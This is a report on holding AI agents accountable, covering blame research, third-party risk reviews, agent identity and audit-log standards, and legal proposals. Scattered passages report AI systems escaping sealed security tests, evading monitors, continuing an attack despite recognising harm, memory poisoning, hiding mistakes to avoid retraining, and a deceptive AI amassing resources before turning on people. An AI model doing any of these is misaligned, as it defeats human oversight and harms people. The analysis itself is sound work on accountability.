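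In two studies of 3,559 people, published in 2021, Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that participants wanted to punish automated agents for causing harm, even though they did not attribute any mental state to them. Participants also doubted that punishment would deter the agents or satisfy a wish for retribution, and they opposed giving agents the assets and physical independence that legal punishment would require. The desire to punish an agent could distract people from the company that chose to use it.

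In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less inclined to hold the company legally liable. A company may therefore gain from letting customers blame the software, even if a tribunal rejects the argument.

Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the human driver more than the machine. By analogy, a surveyor who passes on a chatbot's invented reference may be blamed more than the company that built the chatbot.

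Blame can also spread to other AI systems. Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis found that after one chatbot behaved badly, people thought worse of chatbots in general. This happened even when the chatbot had a name, whereas a named human's bad behavior did not lower people's opinions of other humans. A careful developer may therefore lose trust because of a careless rival, and keeps only part of the benefit of its own care. The Piacenzan merchants whom the count of Champagne threatened could press their own town to act, but AI developers have less control over one another.

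Participants in these studies mostly judged invented stories and had lost nothing themselves. They could act quite differently as customers, or as jurors hearing both sides.

### When a developer's name disciplines a model

A developer is the most promising bearer of a model's reputation because it outlasts the model's instances and versions. If the model behaves badly, the developer can lose customers or be sued, and to avoid further losses it can retrain the model, restrict its tools or delay its successor. Cotra (2026) mentions in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. This can work even if the model doesn't care about its reputation, as long as the developer does and can identify what went wrong.

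Silent updates make it harder for customers to tell whether the model is at fault. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A user whose assistant suddenly gets worse may suspect their own wording. Once a company withdraws a version, outsiders can no longer rerun an incident to see what caused it. AISI's researchers could replay theirs only because they still had access to Mythos 5.

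Anyone can download a model with open weights, and the developer's name may then disappear altogether. A firm can modify the model and sell it as its own product, so people use the product's name when they complain. The firm can still face consequences for the product's faults, but an anonymous operator like Rathbun's may face none.

### What outsiders can check

Some harms are visible only to the developer. In four cases, Claude models reached the open internet during security tests that were supposed to be sealed off. Anthropic searched its own transcripts for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. No outsider could have begun such a search without the company's help. Developers can also miss problems. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged the model's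 behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or conduct that their developer did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

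The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A customer who relied on that evidence would have rated the monitoring higher than the reviewers did.

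More access solved only part of this problem. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over the risk analysis they published (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). The following month, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

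METR can still disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers who cannot see the redacted evidence have to decide how far to trust METR, much as a New York wholesaler had to trust the Mercantile Agency's unnamed correspondents.

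## Agent identifiers and action logs in standards, law and use

Scott Shambaugh could see which account had attacked him, but he could not trace its name to a person. An agent identifier is a unique label that lets others trace an AI agent's actions, ideally to someone who can answer for them. An action log, or audit trail, is a record of what the agent did, when, and on whose authority. Claude Tag's channel accounts provide both within one firm. Tracing an action is harder when it passes through agents that belong to several companies.

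### An order that passes through three agents

Suppose the roofer tells his AI agent to buy 600 new slates for no more than £900. His agent asks a broker's agent to find them, and the broker's agent orders from a merchant's agent. Old slates arrive with a bill for £1,100. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a traveller who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the traveller can't tell which of three agents was at fault, and so doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

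Many services can't tell an agent from its user. South explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online identity, that they often log an agent's request as if the user had made it. Under the proposed remedy, the roofer signs in to an authorisation server, run by his firm or an outside company, and approves what the agent may do. The server then issues an access token, a digital pass that names the roofer as the person who gave the authority and the agent as the party using it.

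The token doesn't record exactly what the roofer asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this with signed documents called mandates. An intent mandate records his instruction to buy 600 new slates for at most £900. A cart mandate approves a specific basket, and the agent can sign it on his behalf only if the basket meets his conditions exactly. It couldn't sign for old slates at £1,100, because they aren't new and they exceed his price limit.

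When the roofer's agent hands the job to the broker's agent, it should pass on less authority than it has, perhaps only permission to buy slates. It can ask the server for a narrower token each time, or use a type of token that it can narrow itself. The second method is faster. But if the roofer changes his mind, he has no reliable way to cancel tokens that agents have already passed on. South suggests limiting how many operations each token allows, so that a token cancelled late can do less damage.

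In the design by Kühlewind and Birkholz, each party records its own part, and a shared trace number links the records.

| Step | Who records it | What the record could settle |
|---|---|---|
| The roofer gives his instruction | The app he uses | Whether he asked for new slates and set a limit |
| His agent delegates the search | The roofer's agent | Whether it passed on both conditions |
| The broker's agent places the order | The broker's agent | Whether it changed or dropped a condition |
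| The merchant accepts the order | The merchant's system | What the broker's agent actually ordered, and at what price |

If the first two records mention new slates and the order does not, the broker's agent made the mistake and the roofer can take it up with the broker. If all three mention new slates, someone at the merchant's yard may have loaded the wrong pallet, which no record of the agents' messages would show.

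### What the identifier names

An identifier could refer to a company, a model version or a single running copy. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose identifying instances, which they treat as roughly equivalent to one chat session with one user. Two instances of the same model can behave differently because their instructions differ or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would combine a unique string with information such as the instance's safety certificates, its past incidents, and links to any instance that created it. If one agent launched a thousand others to spread propaganda, an investigator could follow those links back to it.

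A new instance has no past, so its own record can't help predict how it will behave. Chan and colleagues therefore allow an ID to list incidents for the user, the model version or a whole family of versions. Those longer records could give the merchant useful information about the broker's agent, though they combine the conduct of many instances.

An ID is also worthless if others can forge or copy it. A fraudster might alter a genuine ID on its way to the merchant, invent one and claim that a trusted company issued it, or attach a real ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures guard against the first two. Preventing the third requires a technical link between the ID and what the agent sends. Even then, the merchant has to trust whoever wrote the ID.

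### What makes a log usable

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an investigator needs to learn from a log: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy.

Logs can fail on any of these. A log may show that the broker's agent searched a price list without showing what it searched for. It may record the final order but omit an earlier attempt that a spending check blocked, so a reader can't tell whether the order was an ordinary purchase or a successful attempt to get round the check. However many entries it has, a log with no field for whether slates are new or old can't show whether the agent followed the roofer's instruction.

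Nian and colleagues rank a log's protection against tampering in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, an append-only log stops people from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, a hash chain gives each entry a code calculated from the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the links after it. At the highest, digital signatures also let outsiders check the log without relying on the company that kept it.

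If the logs are missing, investigators may still be able to tell from the text which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution accuracy at the level of whole agents was only 22% to 24%. The method also requires someone to build in the pattern beforehand, and it can't show whether an agent broke a rule.

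### What a log proves and what it prevents

A signed log can prove that nobody has altered an entry since someone signed it, but not that the entry was true. If the broker's agent falsely wrote that the roofer had agreed to £1,100, the entry would still pass a signature check. The roofer's app would show no such approval, which is a good reason for each party to keep its own record. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want the store of records to be logically separate from the agent, because an agent's own log can't settle a dispute with an outsider.

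People read the log only after the old slates are on the lorry, so preventing the purchase requires a check before the agent acts. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that can allow an action, block it or hold it for a person to approve. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a chosen set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. Attackers who knew how it worked might do better. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so checking and logging each action need not slow an agent noticeably.

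A log can also prevent harm indirectly, because a broker who expects to pay for his agent's mistakes has a reason to fix the agent. This works only if somebody reads the log and can make him pay. Whether the agent itself can be deterred is a separate dispute.

### What the law requires and what remains a proposal

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Buying slates is not a high-risk use, so the roofer's order would probably fall outside Article 12 even after those dates. The Act also requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but as Chan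 and colleagues point out, they may still not know which one.

Other laws can require records whether or not AI is involved. Kühlewind and Birkholz mention European payment rules and American accounting rules that require companies to be able to show who authorised a transaction. The United States has no federal law on AI identity, according to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026).

Researchers, AI companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 made traceable identity one of ten principles for managing AI agents. Under this principle, others should be able to establish which agent did what, for whom and with what permission. Each agent should have a verifiable identifier and credentials that expire, cover only specified actions and that the agent cannot transfer. Developers should also announce major changes to a model so that deployers can renew its credentials.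 This would help when a new version keeps an old name, though the principle is non-binding.

China's plans are more centralised. In 2026 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, called for a single registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared abilities and compliance certificates. A national standards committee is drafting identity codes for agents and their individual instances. A state-run register could make it difficult to abandon a bad record, but it would also give the state a list of agents and the companies behind them.

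The Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, develops many of the technical standards on which the internet runs. The design by Kühlewind and Birkholz is an individual draft with no formal standing there, and it expires in March 2027 unless they renew it. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request filed in May 2026, Kühlewind asked for an exploratory session on the subject. The IETF declined the request in July, but an AUDIT session did take place at its San Francisco meeting later in the year, as Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

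### Whether these systems work

In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged it too early to say whether identity systems for agents would be effective or practical at scale. Later reviews have mostly found gaps. Otsuka and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that no single standard covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. Existing standards handle a single delegation well but not a chain of delegations like the roofer's.

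Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give each agent its own identity, while 45.6% run agents on shared keys, which work like a shared password. If five agents share a key and one of them orders the wrong slates, the log doesn't show which agent placed the order.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (August 2026), also lists identity standards among the missing infrastructure. They explain that a company can control all the agents in its own systems, but once its agents deal with others, it depends on shared rules that it can't impose alone. Both reviews assess designs and documents, so they can't show whether identified agents cause less harm than anonymous ones.

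### Half a million ratings from few hands

The largest body of data from actual use comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and other blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It launched in January 2026 with separate registries for identities, feedback and checks of agents' work. Shen, Zhang and colleagues counted 530,266 identity registrations and 505,567 calls to the feedback function in data to 1 September 2026, which they added to their 2025 survey, *Web3 × AI Agents*.

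The feedback came from 21,872 addresses, an average of about 23 entries each. An address is an account on the ledger, and one person can open many, so the number of people could be smaller. On BNB Chain, 29,626 entries came from 108 addresses. On the Gnosis network, every entry came from a single address. A client who checked only whether an agent's feedback was good, and not which addresses it came from, would not notice this.

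Concentrated feedback may still be genuine, since a marketplace could collect honest ratings from thousands of customers and post them all from one address. But the client would then have to trust the marketplace, and the number of entries would add little assurance. Because anyone can post feedback cheaply, an agent's owner can also post praise for it, as restaurants appear to have done for themselves on Yelp.

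The number of registered agents is unreliable too. On the Monad network, 8,581 addresses registered about 1.2 agents each, which Shen and colleagues think is consistent with people opening accounts to collect free tokens. A limit on registrations per address would not stop this. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each, and they could still do so even with a check that a real person owns each address.

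An ERC-8004 identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, along with the feedback attached to it. A dishonest operator could therefore abandon an identity with a bad record and buy one with a good record. After a transfer, the record may describe an agent that the new owner does not run. Shen and colleagues conclude that the registries show that a record exists, but not that it is meaningful. They recommend making registration and feedback more costly, for instance with a deposit, which raises the problems of fees and bonds described earlier.

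### The privacy of the people behind the agents

A record detailed enough to settle the dispute over the slates also reveals a lot about the roofer. If the merchant's agent can read in his full instruction that he will pay up to £900, the merchant has little reason to offer him the slates for £750.

Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Her visits to airline websites would reveal much less than this request does. No company in the transaction needs to know all these details, but if her agent uses the same identifier everywhere, several companies could combine what each has learned about her.

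Designers can limit the harm to privacy by revealing less. Cryptographic methods can prove a single fact while hiding the rest, so a merchant can check that an agent has permission to buy without learning who gave it. South considers it a significant challenge to fit these methods into existing standards and regulations. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a user's identity only where the stakes are high, and perhaps showing it only to government authorities. They warn that a data breach could still expose it, as happened to millions of South Koreans whose details websites had stored.

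*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open when an ID should be traceable to the user, and how to stop attackers from using IDs to target agents and the people they work for. One compromise would be to give a roofer's agent a lasting pseudonym, with a sealed record linking it to his name that only a court could open. Merchants could still combine their records and build up a picture of his business. Using a different pseudonym with each merchant would prevent this, but merchants could then no longer warn each other if his agent ordered slates and never paid.

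## Arguments over whether a sanction can reach the AI itself

Suppose the logs of the slate order show that the broker's agent dropped the roofer's condition that the slates be new. The broker will lose money if he has to pay for the return. Whether the record also changes what the agent does next time depends on how the record reaches the agent, which can happen in four main ways.

| Route | What changes | Best word for it |
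|---|---|---|
| The agent reads that someone is recording its actions | The text that one instance works from | Deterrence, if the agent expects the record to hinder its task |
| Software puts the agent's history into later tasks | The text that later instances work from | Correction, while the history stays in use |
| The developer retrains the model on the incident | The weights of a later version | Correction |
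| Users and deployers drop the version | Which versions people run | Selection |

A warning can deter an agent that feels no fear. If the broker's agent is trying to complete the order and reads that the merchant cancels any order that breaks the buyer's conditions, dropping a condition could prevent it from finishing the task. But an agent might also take more care when it reads a warning or a mention of logs because training has linked such text with careful conduct, whatever the penalty. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying the penalty and seeing whether the agent's conduct changes.

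A note in the agent's history, such as a reminder to pass on every condition, can correct its work, but only for this broker and only while the note lasts. Retraining has a wider and more lasting effect. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) makes an update to the AI the last step of accountability, after the questions and any sanction, because the purpose is to improve future conduct. Retraining can do this even if the model never expected it. A model that expected retraining and tried to avoid it might behave better, but it would also have a reason to hide its mistakes.

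Dropping a version teaches that version nothing, but the lost business may deter the developer from releasing another careless model.

### The case against reputations for agents

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation can't govern agents built from language models. They list eight preconditions for it to work:

1. Persistent identity: the party that people rated is the one they deal with later.
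2. Behavioural continuity: its past conduct predicts its future conduct.
3. Iteration: the same parties deal with each other repeatedly.
4. Memory: the party and the community both keep a record of what happened.
5. Observability: others see its conduct or get reliable reports.
6. Sanction sensitivity: a bad name costs it something, and this changes its conduct.
7. Costly identity: it can't cheaply start again under a new name.
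8. Social learning: others see the penalty and take warning.

Hu and colleagues think people more or less meet these conditions because each person has one lasting body that can suffer and can't be copied. AI agents are made of replaceable parts, their personas change easily, their memory can be detached, and copying them costs almost nothing. Hu and colleagues trace four failures to these differences.

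| What fails | Why | Preconditions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the agent | An operator can replace its parts behind the same name, or run the same agent under a new one | 1, 7 |
| Predicting its conduct | Its persona shifts with its instructions and can drift during a conversation, and updates change it silently | 2, 3, 5 |
| Trusting its record | The rating no longer describes whatever is now acting under the name | Follows from the other failures |
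| Reforming it | Its weights stay fixed in use, its operator can wipe its memory, and a fresh copy can replace it | 4, 6, 8 |

They mainly argue that a rating attaches to a label, such as a name or an account, while conduct depends on the model, instructions, tools and memory behind it. The broker could earn good ratings with a careful model and then run a cheap one under the same name. He could also abandon a bad name, or copy a well-regarded agent and alter the copy. A dishonest agent could build a good record in hours through thousands of small honest deals and then cheat on a large one. Registries such as ERC-8004 don't prevent a broker from swapping models, because they tie a record to an address, whatever software runs behind it.

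Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail" to show why punishment would not reform an agent. Software tells an agent that it has served time for misconduct, and the agent writes that it is sorry and will do better. But the agent loses the lesson once someone clears its context window. Outsiders may also be able to tamper with stored memories. In one attack that Hu and colleagues cite, people planted false memories in agents 98.2% of the time using only queries.

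They compare agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, who have two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. Courts have disagreed for decades about whether to judge the whole person, judge each state separately or treat the states as symptoms. They argue that agents are an even harder case because agents don't even share a body. The comparison shows how much the law relies on continuity, but it can't show how well a record predicts what a particular piece of software will do.

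Hu and colleagues conclude that people should set limits before an agent acts instead of rating it afterwards. They propose tying an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. Software would also monitor the agent's actions as it worked, and restrict or stop it if it departed from a declared specification. This would prevent the broker's agent from placing an order that lacked one of the roofer's conditions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how small a change should count, and that agents may learn to evade the monitoring.

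### Firms, versions and players without bodies

One objection is that companies have no bodies either, yet their reputations work. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation rests on human ones, since shareholders lose money, employees lose jobs and executives may go to prison. Their answer is good, but it also shows how an agent's reputation could work. A firm can replace its staff, premises and products while keeping its name, and customers still get some protection because the people who choose the replacements have something to lose. A broker who changes the model behind his agent's name is in much the same position as those people, provided he can't dissociate himself from the record.

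They accept that holding the operator responsible works for many of today's services, but expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents and people lose track of what is being done for them. Eventually there may be nobody to hold responsible, for instance when an agent earns enough to pay its own running costs after its owner has gone. The operator of MJ Rathbun, an AI agent, was already out of reach because they were anonymous.

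They reply to the objection that models are becoming safer and more consistent by arguing that better training may make the persona more stable but does not remove the other three differences. Models that kept learning during use might remember consequences, but their conduct would also keep changing, which would make old ratings less informative. Human character changes too, but nobody can copy a person, run the copies in parallel or restore the person to an earlier state.

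Retraining arguably meets some of the preconditions for sanctioning an AI, at the level of the version or the product line. A version is a fixed set of weights that a developer can identify and test. If the developer retrains after each incident, later versions carry the effects of earlier mistakes, which gives the product line a kind of memory and a response to sanctions. Hu and colleagues object that retraining is a technical process carried out by operators, not moral growth. But the next person affected still needs the fault fixed, whether or not the model has grown morally.

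Hu and Rong, in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, make a more practical objection. They argue that accountability requires "consequence reception", in which a penalty durably changes whatever produced the act. Updating the weights is not enough, because someone can keep running a copy of the old weights and later training can undo the change. Customers of a hosted service can guard against both if the developer names the version in use and somebody repeats the tests after each update. Copies that people have already downloaded remain a problem, as with any retired version.

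Reputation also needs less than the eight preconditions suggest. Selection can spread cooperation among Nowak and Sigmund's simulated players, which have no bodies and feel nothing. Friedman and Resnick's model preserves most cooperation by making newcomers accept worse treatment at first, although Hu and colleagues write that the two proved cooperation collapses when players can change names freely. Hu and colleagues' argument is strongest against ratings that follow a name alone. If the record followed an exact configuration, as their proposal would allow, customers could learn quite a lot from it.

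### Thin identity, thick identity and the A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, agree that agents lack a stable identity but think the law could create one. They imagine a user who lets Claude speed up her home internet. Claude launches 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because her network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then, some of the agents involved no longer exist.

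Thin identity ties each action to a person or firm that may have to answer for it. Thick identity picks out an AI actor with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever chose the action. Arbel and colleagues think both are necessary. If the law could punish only Wal-Mart when an employee committed murder, the employee, who alone knew of the plan, would have no legal reason not to commit it. Similarly, a user can't check every decision an AI agent makes, since that would defeat the purpose of delegating.

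They use a pair of twins to explain why a penalty has to fit the structure of an agent's goals. Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. Punishing Anna won't deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about her. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. Copies of a model could fit either case, depending on whether each copy's goal is for the task to get done or to do the task itself.

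One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The owner would give a managing AI a cryptographic key for issuing limited permissions to other AIs. Anything done with a valid permission would legally be the A-corp's act, so the A-corp could not blame a rogue subagent. A public registry would link the A-corp to its owner, which provides thin identity. The owner would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could hold them liable for more if, for example, they had underfunded the A-corp or used it to hide fraud.

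Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the A-corp's need for money and computing power. Paying damages would leave it with less of both, so a manager pursuing any goal would have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with AIs that shared its goal. A manager instructed to book a flight to Istanbul might let an AI that favours Copenhagen compare taxis but not buy tickets. A-corps that gave control to the wrong AIs would waste their assets and fail, while better-organised ones would survive. Arbel and colleagues expect many firms and agents to avoid the system if they can, so they want the law eventually to require registration and to make businesses check for it.

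Arbel and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that they treat software as if it had human desires. They reply that a penalty only has to interfere with goal-directed behaviour, whether or not the software feels anything. The second is that a deceptive AI could use an A-corp to gather resources before turning on people. They reply that courts could see and seize those resources, that a lawful way to acquire resources would make going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would want to stop it. This reply is less convincing, because the worry is about an AI that obeys until seizure no longer works. The third is that AIs might come to control much of the economy. They think that the wealth might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that voters could tax and regulate A-corps.

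### Whether an A-corp would have coherent goals

The argument from incentives assumes that the first manager already has a lasting goal and plans ahead for it. A language model's goals depend partly on its prompt, so two copies with different instructions could use the same key for different ends. In the reputation experiments among strangers, agents with a simple record of their partners cooperated less as further rounds became more likely, which a player who plans ahead should not do. In a simulation by Arbel and colleagues, models adjust to changing legal payoffs. The simulation can show that a model responds to a penalty it reads about, but an A-corp would also need its manager to keep the same goal for months.

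Selection might produce coherence where planning fails, but only after badly run A-corps have harmed people. It also favours whatever keeps an A-corp solvent, which could include harm that nobody traces to it. The owner may also interfere with selection by adding money to a failing A-corp or withdrawing it from a successful one. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a note that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might take the assets as dividends and close the company. The manager would then have less reason to protect the assets.

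Hu and Rong add that a fine takes money from the legal body without changing the AIs that make its decisions, and that selection removes A-corps without teaching the AIs inside them. Both points are fair if the aim is reform, but a sanction can deter an AI without changing or teaching it. A roofer can avoid a fine that he has never had to pay, and an AI manager could do the same if it read the law and the accounts before each decision. It would also have to act on what it read. In the replays of the UK security incident, Mythos 5 could explain that an attack would hurt a real person and still carried on, although the edits made for those replays concerned harm to someone else, not a loss to the model.

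An A-corp may also have too little to lose for a sanction to deter it. Suppose it can save £1,000 by skipping a safety check, which creates a 10% chance of £50,000 in damage. The expected damage is £5,000. But if a court could take only £5,000 from the A-corp, its own expected loss is £500, so it gains by skipping the check. It would have a reason to do the check only if a court could take more than £10,000. A minimum deposit or compulsory insurance would help, but either would impose the costs described earlier on honest agents.

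### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers because it is useful to do so. The community can confer some of them without the others. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. An AI might similarly be able to sign contracts and pay damages without having a vote, and nobody would have to settle what it feels first.

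Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is maritime law. When a ship's owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. They suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's funds or revoke its registration. They doubt that requiring a human sponsor for every agent would be enough, because sponsors die, hide or argue that they could not have foreseen what the agent did. They also borrow from Roman law, which let a slave owner set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with, and limited the owner's liability to the fund's value. A modern version might be an escrow account or insurance for each agent.

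Ship arrest is a good precedent for compensating victims, but a weaker one for deterring an AI. Arresting a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back, and the ship cannot be copied. An agent without an owner may have funds worth seizing, but a copy of it can keep operating elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues recognise this and want to make identities harder to abandon, for instance through deposits, non-transferable identities, and records of which agent created which. Companies that run the underlying models could also refuse to serve a sanctioned agent, although an agent running on downloaded weights would not need them.

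They also describe a system that spreads penalties to an agent's supervisors, its peers and the agents it creates. This resembles the pressure that the count of Champagne put on every merchant from Piacenza. It could make agents and their operators watch one another, but it could also harm the innocent, as the count's pressure did.

### Holding only people and firms liable

Many lawyers would not direct sanctions at the AI itself. Arbel and colleagues quote the law professor Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings when AI causes harm. They also cite Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who would keep responsibility with people and the firms that deploy AI agents, and Lynn LoPucki, who would ban companies run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime.

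People and firms already have much of what the other proposals try to build for AIs, including assets to lose and a future to protect. Making the AI liable as well could weaken the pressure on people and firms, if a firm could put a risky agent in a separate company with little money and let that company fail. The Air Canada tribunal ordered a refund without relying on a theory of AI identity.

The main danger is that the law will blame whoever was nearest. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Hu and Rong recount that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the emergency braking for the tests. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation, while Uber faced no criminal liability. Vasquez was partly to blame, because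 investigators found she had been looking at her phone, but she had not chosen to disable the emergency braking. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

Hu and Rong would therefore allow high-stakes agents only under a responsible person or organisation that can intervene as the agent acts, has the authority to stop it, and is liable in proportion to its actual control. They count Air Canada as another crumple zone because the airline couldn't intervene in the chatbot's conversation as it happened. That seems too generous to the airline, which chose to use the chatbot and could test it, correct it or take it down. Control over an agent's design and deployment often matters more than the ability to interrupt it, and requiring that ability would rule out many agents that are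 useful because they work faster than people can follow.

Existing law may not reach everyone with that kind of control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October that the White House wanted lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts warned that American law might not cover rogue agents. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, found in December that gaps in liability remained, especially for model developers. Legislators could close many of these gaps by extending the duties of developers and deployers, without making any AI a legal person.

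The hardest case for this approach is an agent that keeps running after its owner dies. Somebody still supplies the computers it runs on, so a court could order that host to switch it off. But Hu and Rong point out that some decentralised networks are built to resist such orders. Whether or not the agent is switched off, a victim would need a fund to claim from, which compulsory insurance taken out while the owner was alive might provide.

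Most cases will be more like the one with the slates. If the broker told his agent to ignore buyers' conditions, he should pay. If the model drops conditions for thousands of customers, the developer is better placed to fix the problem and should bear more of the cost. The clerk who approved the order had little chance of catching the mistake, because the agent gave her 400 orders to review that day.
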